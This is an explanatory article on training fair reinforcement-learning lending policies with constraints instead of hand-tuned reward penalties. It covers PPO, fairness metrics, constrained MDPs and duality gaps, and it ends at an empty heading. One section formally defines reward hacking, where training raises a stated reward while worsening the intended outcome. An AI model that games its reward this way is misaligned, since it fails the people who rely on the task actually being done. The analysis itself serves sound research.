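# Training fair policies with constraints instead of hand-tuned rewards

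## What is a fair policy, and how is one trained?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions. After each decision the program receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the program to increase its total reward over time. Researchers have tested many of the methods on video games and simulated robots, but the same methods can also decide who gets a loan or a vaccine. In these uses, a program can achieve a high total reward while treating one group of people badly. For example, if the reward is a bank's profit, nothing in the training discourages a large difference in approval rates between two groups.

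Designers have two main ways to make a trained program fairer. They can subtract a weighted penalty for unfairness from the reward, choosing the weight in advance. Or they can leave the reward as it is and set a limit that the program has to respect, such as a difference in approval rates between groups of at most 5 percentage points. Both methods require a precise definition of "fair". In this literature, a policy (the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation) counts as fair when some measured difference between groups is small enough. This definition is narrow, and whether a policy meets it depends heavily on which difference the designer measures.

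### A bank and its applicants

Much of the research uses a lending example from *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018). A bank sees applicants from two groups, and one group has lower credit scores on average. People with higher scores are more likely to repay. The bank earns money on a repaid loan and loses it on a default. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, so today's decisions change the applicants the bank sees later.

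Because of this feedback, a fixed set of past records is a poor test of a lending policy. Srinivasan (2020) writes in *ML-fairness-gym*, a Google post about simulation tools, that the records may lack outcomes for people who never got a loan and cannot show how the policy would change the scores of later applicants. Researchers therefore mostly study the problem in simulation.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) simulates lending to applicants with scores from 1 to 10. A repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one, a default lowers it by one, and a rejection leaves it unchanged. The bank gains 0.2 units on a repaid loan, loses 0.8 on a default and gets nothing from a rejection. If an applicant repays with probability *p*, a loan earns the bank 0.2*p* − 0.8(1 − *p*) on average, or *p* − 0.8. The bank therefore breaks even when *p* is 80%, but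 a loan raises the applicant's score on average whenever *p* is above 50%.

Between 50% and 80%, a loan costs the bank money on average but still improves the applicant's score. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, call people in this range "investment candidates". A bank that considers only the next loan rejects all of them, but it may lend to some of them if it plans further ahead. Reinforcement learning is designed for problems like deciding when to make these loans.

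### States, actions and values

The *state* is the information the policy uses to decide, which here is the applicant's score and group. The *action* is to approve or reject. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. To add up rewards over time, researchers usually multiply a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, one unit of profit ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. The sum of these discounted rewards is the *discounted return*.

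Three quantities follow from it, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, defines in the standard way. The *value function* is the expected return from a state *s* when the policy π makes all the decisions:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The *Q-function*, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy afterwards. The *advantage*, $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in the same state.

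Suppose an applicant with a score of 6 repays with probability 0.78, and would repay with probability 0.88 at a score of 7. The applicant will return exactly once, and the bank will then lend only above its break-even point. A loan today loses 0.02 on average, but with probability 0.78 the applicant returns with a score of 7, and a second loan then earns 0.08 on average. With γ = 0.9, approving today has a Q-value of −0.02 + 0.9 × 0.78 × 0.08, or about 0.036. Rejecting has a Q-value of zero because the applicant returns with the same score and the bank rejects them again. If the policy currently approves half of such first-time applicants, the value of the state is 0.018. Approval then has an advantage of +0.018 and rejection has an advantage of −0.018, even though today's loan loses money on average.

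### How training changes the policy

Write θ for the adjustable numbers inside the network. A *policy-gradient* method lets the current policy make a batch of decisions, estimates the advantage of each one, and then shifts θ so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. The direction of the shift is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

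The part that begins with ∇ is the change in θ that most quickly raises the probability of the action just taken. The estimated advantage in front of it, $\hat A_t$, determines whether to move that way or the opposite way, and how far. Dividing the sum by *N*, the number of decisions in the batch, gives an average, written as $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ in the next formula. In practice, a second network usually learns the value function and supplies the estimates.

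The weakness of this method is that one batch describes only the policy that produced it. If training takes many steps on the same data, the policy can move so far that the estimates no longer apply, and performance can collapse. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed, deals with this by taking away the incentive for large moves. Let $R_t(\theta)$ be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises

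$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(R_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(R_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two ends of the range and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the old policy approved our applicant with probability 0.5 and approval has a positive advantage. Raising the probability to 0.6 improves the objective. Raising it beyond 0.6 brings no further gain, because the ratio has passed 1.2. The minimum matters for moves in the wrong direction: if a bad action has become more likely, the objective counts the whole loss. After several passes over the batch, the new policy replaces the old one and collects fresh data.

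Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82 on average. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, largely because of one very low score. PPO remains a reference method. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, presents PPO's clipped objective as background.

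The policy update itself also involves a choice between a penalty and a limit. Trust region policy optimisation, an older method, puts a hard limit on how far the new policy may move from the old one. According to Schulman and colleagues, it uses a limit because a single penalty weight rarely suits different problems, or even the whole of one training run. Their own results are less clear-cut, since fixed weights between 0.3 and 10 scored from 0.62 to 0.72, and weights adjusted during training scored from 0.68 to 0.74.

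### Measuring the gap between groups

To account for fairness, the designer also has to choose a rate and compare it across groups. The table shows one round of decisions about 40 invented applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20 | 20 |
| Would repay | 16 | 8 |
| Approved, would repay | 12 | 4 |
| Approved, would default | 2 | 1 |
| Approval rate | 14/20 = 70% | 5/20 = 25% |
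| Approval rate among those who would repay | 12/16 = 75% | 4/8 = 50% |

*Demographic parity* means equal approval rates. Here the gap is 45 percentage points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced *equal opportunity*, which means equal approval rates among the people who would repay (equal true positive rates). Here that gap is 25 points.

A policy can satisfy equal opportunity without satisfying demographic parity. Suppose the bank approves three more people from group B, two who would repay and one who would default. Group B's approval rate among repayers rises to 6/8, or 75%, which closes the equal-opportunity gap. But the overall approval rates are now 70% for group A and 40% for group B, so a demographic-parity gap of 30 points remains. Even a bank that lent to everyone who would repay and nobody else would approve 80% of group A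 and 40% of group B.

Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it rules out perfectly accurate decisions whenever repayment rates differ between groups. They also point out that a bank could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants from one group and the same percentage of unqualified applicants from the other. Equal opportunity avoids the first problem. Neither rule guarantees good results over time, though. Liu and colleagues showed that either one can lower the disadvantaged group's average score.

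A practical strength of demographic parity is that a designer can calculate it from the decisions alone, whereas equal opportunity also requires the true outcomes (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025, *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*). A real bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. If it measures equal opportunity only on the people it approved, the gap is always zero, because everyone in that sample got a loan.

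Training can miss a fairness target by a wide margin when outcomes are visible only for approved applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues tested three methods designed to respect constraints or fairness limits under this condition in their lending simulation, with a target gap of at most 0.05. The true gaps were between 0.30 and 0.41, compared with 0.38 for plain PPO, which had no fairness requirement. When they gave one of the three methods the hidden outcomes, its gap fell to 0.05. Their own method, which predicts the missing outcomes and encourages the bank to approve some riskier applicants, reached 0.03 without seeing them. Many simulations assume that the hidden outcomes are known, which makes equal opportunity look easier to enforce than it would be for a lender.

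A third measure, from *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2021), requires two groups' expected discounted returns, which count all future rewards, to differ by at most ε. The reward has to be something that matters to the people concerned, such as users' satisfaction with a recommender system, rather than the bank's profit. The choice of reward also determines what equal returns mean. In the loan model of *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), equal average returns mean that both groups get loans equally often, which is demographic parity again.

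Equal long-run return is not always possible. Chi and colleagues prove this with an example in which one group starts in a state with a steady reward and the other starts in a state with none. No action moves anyone from one state to the other, so no pair of policies can make the groups' returns equal.

### A limit or a weight

The standard way to state a limit is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which has one return to maximise and limits on others. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, write it as

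$$\max_\pi\; V_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i(\pi) \ge c_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m$$

Here $V_0$ is the expected discounted return of the main reward, profit. Each $V_i$ is the expected discounted return of another reward $r_i$, and $c_i$ is the level $V_i$ must reach.

Demographic parity can be written in this form. Suppose each applicant is equally likely to come from either group. Let $r_1$ be +2 when the bank approves someone from group B, −2 when it approves someone from group A, and 0 otherwise. The average of $r_1$ at any step is then group B's approval rate minus group A's. If this gap is constant, its discounted sum over an endless series of applicants is the gap divided by 1 − γ. To keep group B's rate no more than 5 percentage points below group A's at γ = 0.9, the designer sets $c_1$ = −0.05/0.1 = −0.5. A second constraint with the signs reversed limits the gap in the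 other direction. If the gap varies over time, the constraints apply to its discounted average, so a good later period can offset a bad early one.

The penalised form puts everything into one objective:

$$\max_\pi\; V_0(\pi) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i V_i(\pi)$$

Paternain and colleagues write $w_i(V_i(\pi) - c_i)$ inside the sum, but with fixed weights the term $w_i c_i$ is a constant, so the limits $c_i$ have no effect on which policy is best. The problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning with the single reward $r_0 + \sum_i w_i r_i$, and choosing the weights amounts to designing a reward.

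The example of the 40 applicants shows how a limit differs from a penalty in practice. The bank's original decisions earn 0.8 units with an approval gap of 45 points. The version with three extra approvals earns 0.4 units with a gap of 30. If these are the only two options and the limit is 30 points, the bank must choose the second. With a penalty, the choice depends on the weight given to each point of the gap. At 0.02 units per point the bank does better to keep the 45-point gap, and at 0.03 it does better to switch. The bank can't tell which gap a weight will produce without working out the alternatives, which in a realistic problem means training a policy for each weight. Paternain and colleagues make the same complaint in general terms, that a weight has no straightforward relation to the level the final policy reaches.

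Training at many weights can still be useful when nobody has decided on a limit yet. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) vary the weight to produce a range of lending policies that the bank and its applicants could choose from.

In *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022) leave the reward unchanged and adjust PPO's advantage estimates instead. In the abstract, they describe this as working "without reward engineering", by which they mean without having to fix the trade-off between utility and fairness in advance, usually as weights. Fixing it in advance leaves the trained policy open to the objection that the weights were badly chosen.

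## Why is fairness hard to write into a reward?

The lending problem does not determine how much weight the reward should give to fairness. Profit is measured in money and an approval gap in percentage points, so choosing a weight means deciding how much profit one point of gap is worth. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that fixed penalties are therefore a poor way to impose requirements on deep learning systems. It limits this argument to non-negotiable requirements and does not object to penalties that start only beyond a stated limit.

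### What is one point of gap worth?

Designers of self-driving cars face the same problem. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that there is no obvious way to convert these penalties into one another. One remedy they suggest is to express everything in money. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which lets a designer put a price on a small change in the risk of death. A bank could try the same with fairness, but people who disagree about how much fairness matters would also disagree about its price.

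Even a well-chosen weight may stop working when something else changes. In the earlier example, cutting the approval gap from 45 points to 30 cost the bank 0.4 units, so any weight above about 0.027 units per point, such as 0.03, made it switch. Suppose every loan doubles in size. The same switch now costs 0.8 units, so the weight has to exceed about 0.053. At 0.03, the bank goes back to the 45-point gap, even though nobody's view of fairness has changed. With a limit of 30 points, the bank would make the same choice in both cases.

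Ramirez and colleagues argue that in deep learning generally, the effect of a weight depends on the scale and shape of the rest of the objective, so a value that works for one network or task may fail on another. If there are several requirements, the designer has to choose all the weights together.

### Finding a weight by trial and error

In practice, designers try a weight, train the system, look at the result and try again. Ramirez and colleagues show how many runs this can take, using a neural network that had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. Their first two weights left 25% and 85% of the parameters in use, so they kept narrowing the range between those weights. They needed five more runs to get within one percentage point of the target, for a total of seven full training runs, while a constrained method can reach the same target in one.

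A second experiment used a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. It tested 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none produced an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. The experiment also tested a constrained method, which adjusts the weight during training, using the same 20 values as its step size, which sets how fast the weight moves. This method reached the target with 15 of the values and missed only with the five smallest, which moved the weight too slowly. At the target its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target while meeting the requirement.

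The result depends partly on which weights were tried. The jump from 54% to at least 75% happened between two neighbouring weights, 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues say in a footnote that a finer search may well find a weight in between that works. Anyone tuning the classifier by hand would look there next, so the experiment is evidence that tuning a penalty takes extra runs, but it doesn't settle whether a suitable weight exists. Neither experiment involved fairness or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, results also vary from run to run, so a designer might need several runs to judge a single weight. Avoiding the extra runs still saves considerable time, because the constrained method added only about 5% to the time of a training run in the classification task and under 2% in the other.

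### How hand-made rewards go wrong

Research on reward design gives a more direct picture of what happens when experts choose the weights. Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. For nine of them they could compare the total reward of two trips: a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total. In effect, the reward for progress outweighed the penalty for the collision. The other two ranked the trips correctly but still tolerated far too much risk. Even the most cautious of the nine would have favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is not the right standard.)

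All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error. This probably catches the most blatant failures, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward, but subtler errors can survive. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement-learning experts to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as little time hungry as possible, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. 68% of the experts wrote a reward that was fitted too closely to their own choice of algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote one whose best policy differed from what they wanted.

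Booth and colleagues attribute some of these errors to experts scoring each situation by how good it looked, when the algorithm adds the scores up over time. For instance, if being hungry but not thirsty scores as highly as being fed, the best policy is to stand by the water and drink. The error rate was high even though the grid world had only four situations to score, which is a bad sign for designers of lending policies, who also have to balance profit against a gap between groups.

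### Avoiding the penalty by doing nothing

A penalty that is too heavy can instead make an agent overly cautious. Knox and colleagues discuss the possibility that a car penalized heavily for collisions will learn, early in training, that its driving is not yet safe, and then never move. Yu and colleagues raise a similar worry about fairness, that an agent may behave conservatively to avoid the penalty and fail at its task.

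The bank can do this by refusing everyone, which reduces the approval gap to zero. The table adds this option to the previous two and shows profit minus the penalty at three weights.

| | Profit | Gap (points) | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.02 | Weight 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 0.8 | 45 | 0.35 | −0.10 | −0.55 |
| Three more approvals in group B | 0.4 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
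| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a weight of 0.01 the bank keeps its original decisions, and at 0.02 or 0.03 it stops lending. No weight makes the middle option the best of the three. With a limit of 30 points, the bank would choose the middle option, because that earns more than refusing everyone. The bank could still stop lending, but it would have no reason to as long as some policy within the limit makes a profit.

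How often this happens in training is less clear. Yu and colleagues compared their method with a version of PPO that subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the gap exceeded a threshold. The two did about equally well on both reward and fairness in a simulation of vaccine distribution and in a task where an agent divided six units of attention among five sites to detect incidents. With ten sites, the penalised version earned less reward and was less fair than their method. Penalties in the reward can therefore work well, at least on easier problems and when they apply only beyond a threshold.

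### A formal definition of reward hacking

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when training raises the reward that the designer wrote down and worsens the outcome that the designer wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

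$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the first reward but lowers the second. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the owner rewards it for only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, because no change in which rooms it cleans raises the stated reward while lowering the true one. If the owner rewards it for the attic alone, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the stated reward than cleaning the other two rooms.

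The robot has only eight possible policies. When policies can set probabilities for their actions, there are infinitely many of them, and hackability is almost impossible to avoid. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the main theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which applies when the available policies include some policy and all small changes to its probabilities. Under that condition, two reward functions avoid hackability only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because an expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank the policies differently and neither is constant, some change of policy will raise one and lower the other.

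Suppose the right fairness weight is 0.03 and the designer picks 0.02. Moving from the middle option in the table to the original decisions then raises the training objective from −0.20 to −0.10, even though the objective with the right weight falls from −0.50 to −0.55.

This definition is very strict, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is conservative. A single pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, even if the loss is tiny and training would never move from one policy to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition under which reward hacking occurs only if the policy trained on the stated reward does worse, by the true reward, than some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. Under it, a slightly wrong fairness weight would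 count as reward hacking only if the trained policy were worse than, say, the bank's existing practice.

A constraint can also fail in this way if it limits the wrong quantity. For instance, a limit on the equal-opportunity gap among approved applicants would not change any of the bank's decisions, because that gap is always zero.

### Who notices when the requirement gets weaker?

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that weights make designers less accountable, because a designer can relax a fairness requirement by lowering its weight, and to everyone else this looks like routine tuning. In their example, a classifier is supposed to have no fairness gap, but its designers allow a small one to gain accuracy, then report only the accuracy. With a constraint, the designers would have to change the stated limit, which other people can see and dispute.

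This argument is partly convincing, but the benefit comes mostly from publishing the limit. A bank could announce a maximum gap of 5 points, train with any penalty, and let an auditor check the result. It could also train with a constraint and keep the limit secret. The constraint's advantage is that somebody has to write down a number before training begins. The bank still has to check the finished policy on new applicants because, as Ramirez and colleagues concede, a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data.

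### Choosing a limit is also a value judgement

Somebody still has to decide that the limit is 5 points rather than 2 or 10. A limit in points is easier to discuss than a weight, but neither can be derived mathematically.

Sometimes regulators set the fairness limit. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule was a guide for enforcement in employment, and falling below the limit did not by itself prove discrimination. Enforcement also depends on the administration. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which the four-fifths test helps detect. An executive order cannot repeal the underlying statute, but it can change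 the risk an employer faces for breaking the limit.

An outside limit can also fit a particular case badly. If the bank applied the four-fifths rule to its loans and kept approving 70% of group A, it would have to approve at least 56% of group B, which means at least 12 of its 20 applicants, even though only 8 would repay.

The designer also has to choose which gap to limit, and some of the common choices conflict. Suppose the bank approves 75% of the people who would repay and 25% of those who would default in both groups, so its error rates are the same for each group. In group A it approves 12 repayers and 1 defaulter, and in group B it approves 6 repayers and 3 defaulters. Then 92% of its borrowers in group A repay, compared with 67% in group B. This 25-point gap violates *predictive parity*, which requires the two percentages to be equal. To raise group B to 92% without rejecting more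 repayers, the bank would have to approve only about 4% of that group's defaulters, which would make its error rates unequal.

The conflict is general. If a share *p* of a group would repay, and the bank approves a share *t* of the repayers and *f* of the defaulters, the repayment rate among its borrowers is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, this rate differs whenever *p* differs, unless the bank approves no defaulters or no repayers. Chouldechova published this result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), which is about predicting reoffending. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

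Constraints make this conflict harder to overlook, but they do not resolve it. If a designer requires a gap of zero on all three measures, no realistic lending policy will comply, and the violation will show up in training. If the designer instead puts a penalty on each measure, training still produces a policy, and the penalty weights determine which group bears which kind of unfairness. Looser limits may be compatible with each other, so the designer has to decide how large a gap to accept on each measure.

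### Showing people the whole trade-off

Cimpean and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify the right balance between performance and fairness in advance. Their framework, FAReL, keeps performance and each fairness measure as separate objectives. It learns many policies with different balances, and the people responsible choose one after seeing which balances are possible. Cimpean and colleagues tested it in simulations of a company hiring applicants modelled on Belgian population statistics and of fraud checks on credit-card payments. They report fairer policies with only a minor loss of performance. They also found that equal treatment of groups did not guarantee similar treatment of similar individuals, or the reverse, so people who compare policies on only one kind of fairness can miss a problem with another.

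Training a separate policy for every balance would take a lot of computation. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead train one network that takes the preference weights as an input. They score outcomes with a formula that sorts people's benefits from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, benefits of 6 and 6 score 6, while benefits of 4 and 10 score 5.8 despite their larger total.

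Seeing the alternatives helps, because people may judge a limit of 5 points differently once they know what they would give up to meet it. However, the choice then depends on who takes part in it. A bank that picks a policy from the curve by itself may choose the most profitable one it can defend. The approach works best when stakeholders use it to prepare a limit, by studying the options, agreeing on a maximum gap, and publishing it.

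### Learning a fairer reward

A second alternative keeps the single reward and lets a program correct it. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, add a learned term to the original reward:

$$R(s,a,g) = R^{\text{original}}(s,a) + \alpha\, R^{\text{correction}}_\phi(s,a,g)$$

Here *g* is the applicant's group and φ is the set of adjustable numbers in the correction. The method first runs the current policy and records its decisions. It then matches applicants who have the same rank within their groups, such as each group's median applicant, and adjusts φ to shrink the difference between their rewards. Finally, it trains the policy on the corrected reward with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO, and the cycle repeats. A fuller version also adjusts the changes in credit scores that the policy observes after a loan.

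The theory behind the method uses a *bisimulation metric*, a distance between two situations that is small when the policy earns similar rewards in both and moves on to similar situations. The difference in expected return between two applicants cannot exceed this distance, so reducing the distance limits that difference. During training, though, these returns are calculated with the corrected reward, so only experiments can show whether the original problem becomes fairer.

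In a lending simulation, plain PPO approved 95% of the people who would repay in the advantaged group and 42% of those in the other group. With the learned reward, it approved essentially all of them in both groups and earned about 8% less. A constrained version of PPO left an average gap of 25 percentage points between the groups, but its constraint applied to returns, not to these approval rates. The results also depend on the simulation, in which lending to almost everybody cost a bank little. Repayment was partly a matter of chance, so a bank had to lend that widely to approve everyone who would repay.

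Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues argue that constrained training assumes the decision-maker is willing to adopt the constraint, whereas a regulator could use their method to change the decision-maker's incentives from outside. But the regulator would still have to choose α, the weight on the correction, and could not use α to specify a gap of at most 5 points.

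## Can a penalty always replace a constraint?

With the right weight, a penalised problem usually has the same best value as the constrained problem it replaces, but solving it may still produce the wrong policy. This explains two seemingly contradictory results from the same four researchers. Paternain and colleagues (2019) proved that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap, and concluded that weights and limits express the same trade-offs. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) described a simple task that no fixed weighting of rewards can solve.

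### What the duality gap measures

The bank in the earlier table had three lending rules: keeping its original decisions (a profit of 0.8 and a gap of 45 points), approving three more applicants in group B (0.4 and 30 points), and refusing everyone (zero for both). If the gap is limited to 30 points, the most profitable rule that meets the limit earns 0.4.

Suppose the bank instead scores each rule as its profit minus *w* × (gap − 30). A rule within the limit then scores at least its own profit, because the term in brackets is zero or negative. So the highest score at any weight is an upper bound on what the bank can earn within the limit. In general notation, the score is the *Lagrangian*:

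$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = V_0(\pi) - \lambda_1\,[c_1 - V_1(\pi)] - \dots - \lambda_m\,[c_m - V_m(\pi)]$$

The nonnegative weights $\lambda_i$ are *Lagrange multipliers*. Each choice of weights gives an upper bound on the best value that a policy within the limits can achieve. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and that best value.

For the three rules, the lowest bound comes at a weight of 0.8/45, or about 0.0178, where the original decisions and refusing everyone tie at 0.533. The best rule within the limit earns 0.4, so the duality gap is 0.133. This gap disappears if the bank can randomise. If it uses its original rule on a random two-thirds of its batches of applicants and refuses everyone in the rest, its average profit is 0.533, which matches the bound. Its average approval gap is 30 points, which meets the limit as stated, though few people would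 call this a fair way to lend.

### Why randomising closes the gap

The general proof works with the *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each pair of state and action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

Every return is a weighted sum of these shares:

$$(1-\gamma)\,V_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r_i(s,a)$$

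Returns are therefore linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy's action probabilities. For example, suppose the bank earns one unit only if it lends to the same applicant twice in a row. Always lending earns 1 and never lending earns 0. If the bank tosses a coin once per applicant and uses the result for both visits, it earns 0.5 on average. If it tosses a new coin at each visit, it earns 0.25 on average.

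A policy without memory can still match the single toss. It lends to half of the new applicants and to everyone who comes back after a first loan. In general, the recipe is to choose each action in proportion to its share in the mixed occupancy measure:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}$$

In the essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári proves that when there are finitely many states and actions, this recipe reproduces the occupancy measure of any policy, even one that uses its whole history. The set of possible occupancy measures is therefore convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member.

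The rest of the proof concerns the best main return at each constraint level. An equal mixture of the occupancy measures of the best policies at a strict level and a loose one meets the level midway between them and earns the average of their returns. The best policy at the midway level must do at least as well, so the curve of best return against constraint level is concave. Every point on a concave curve has a straight line that touches the curve there and never passes below it. The slope of this line gives the penalty weight at which the penalised problem has the same value as the constrained one.

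To replace a constraint with a penalty, Paternain and colleagues require bounded rewards and at least one policy that satisfies every constraint with room to spare. Without that slack, the touching line might have to be vertical, which no finite penalty weight can produce. The constrained quantity must also be a total of rewards, which rules out some group rates that are ratios.

A real policy is a neural network, which may be unable to represent the ideal policy exactly. Suppose that for any policy the network can match the action probabilities in every state with a total error of at most ε. Paternain and colleagues show that the bound from the weighted problems then falls below the true optimum by at most

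$$\left(B_0 + \lVert\lambda\rVert_1 B\right)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $B_0$ and $B$ are the largest sizes of the main reward and the constraint rewards, and $\lVert\lambda\rVert_1$ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. For example, with rewards of size at most 1, multipliers that sum to 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.3, while the largest possible return is 10.

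A penalty can be a poor substitute for a constraint when the policy is too simple. In a small grid world, Paternain and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge, and forced it to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike. The duality gap grew as the groups got larger, and with very large groups the agent could not learn a successful policy. They also concede that most networks in the literature do not meet their condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the spread, of a distribution over actions. A lending network that outputs a probability of approval avoids this particular problem.

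### A task that no weights solve

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider an agent that monitors two regions, R1 and R2, and can also be in a third place, R0. From R0 it must move to R1 or R2, and from either region it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2 and, within those limits, as much time as possible in R0.

Under these limits, the agent can spend at most a third of its time at R0. It can reach this maximum by tossing a fair coin at every step to choose between its two available moves, since it then spends a third of its time at each place in the long run. The best possible value is therefore 1/3.

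If weights replace the limits, the agent earns 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. The table shows what the agent does at several weights. The last column gives the Lagrangian's upper bound, which is the agent's average reward minus (λ₁ + λ₂)/3.

| λ₁, λ₂ | Best behaviour | Share of time in R0 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | Return to R0 every second step | 1/2 | 0.42 |
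| 0.8, 0.5 | Alternate between R0 and R1 | 1/2 | 0.47 |
| 1.5, 0.5 | Stay in R1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 1.5, 1.5 | Stay in R1 or stay in R2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1 | Anything | Anything | 0.33 |

If the weights differ, the agent has no reason to visit the region with the lower weight, so it breaks that region's limit. If they are equal and below 1, it spends half its time in R0, and the other half is too little for two regions that need two-thirds between them. If they are equal and above 1, it settles in one region for ever, because travelling to the other means passing through R0, which pays less. (It could choose its region by a coin toss at the start. Averaged over many runs, this would meet both limits, but every single run would neglect one region, and the agent would never be in R0.)

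That leaves the case where both weights are 1. Every place then gives the same reward, so every policy gets the same total, including policies that ignore a region completely. The upper bound at these weights is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which equals the best possible value. The zero-duality-gap theorem therefore holds here, but maximizing reward with these weights does not necessarily produce the right policy.

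Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state that every optimal policy of the constrained problem is also optimal for the penalised problem at the best weights, but a policy that is optimal for the penalised problem may not solve the constrained one. If only one policy is optimal at those weights, it must also solve the constrained problem. If several tie, some of them may break the limits or earn too little reward.

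### How often do ties matter?

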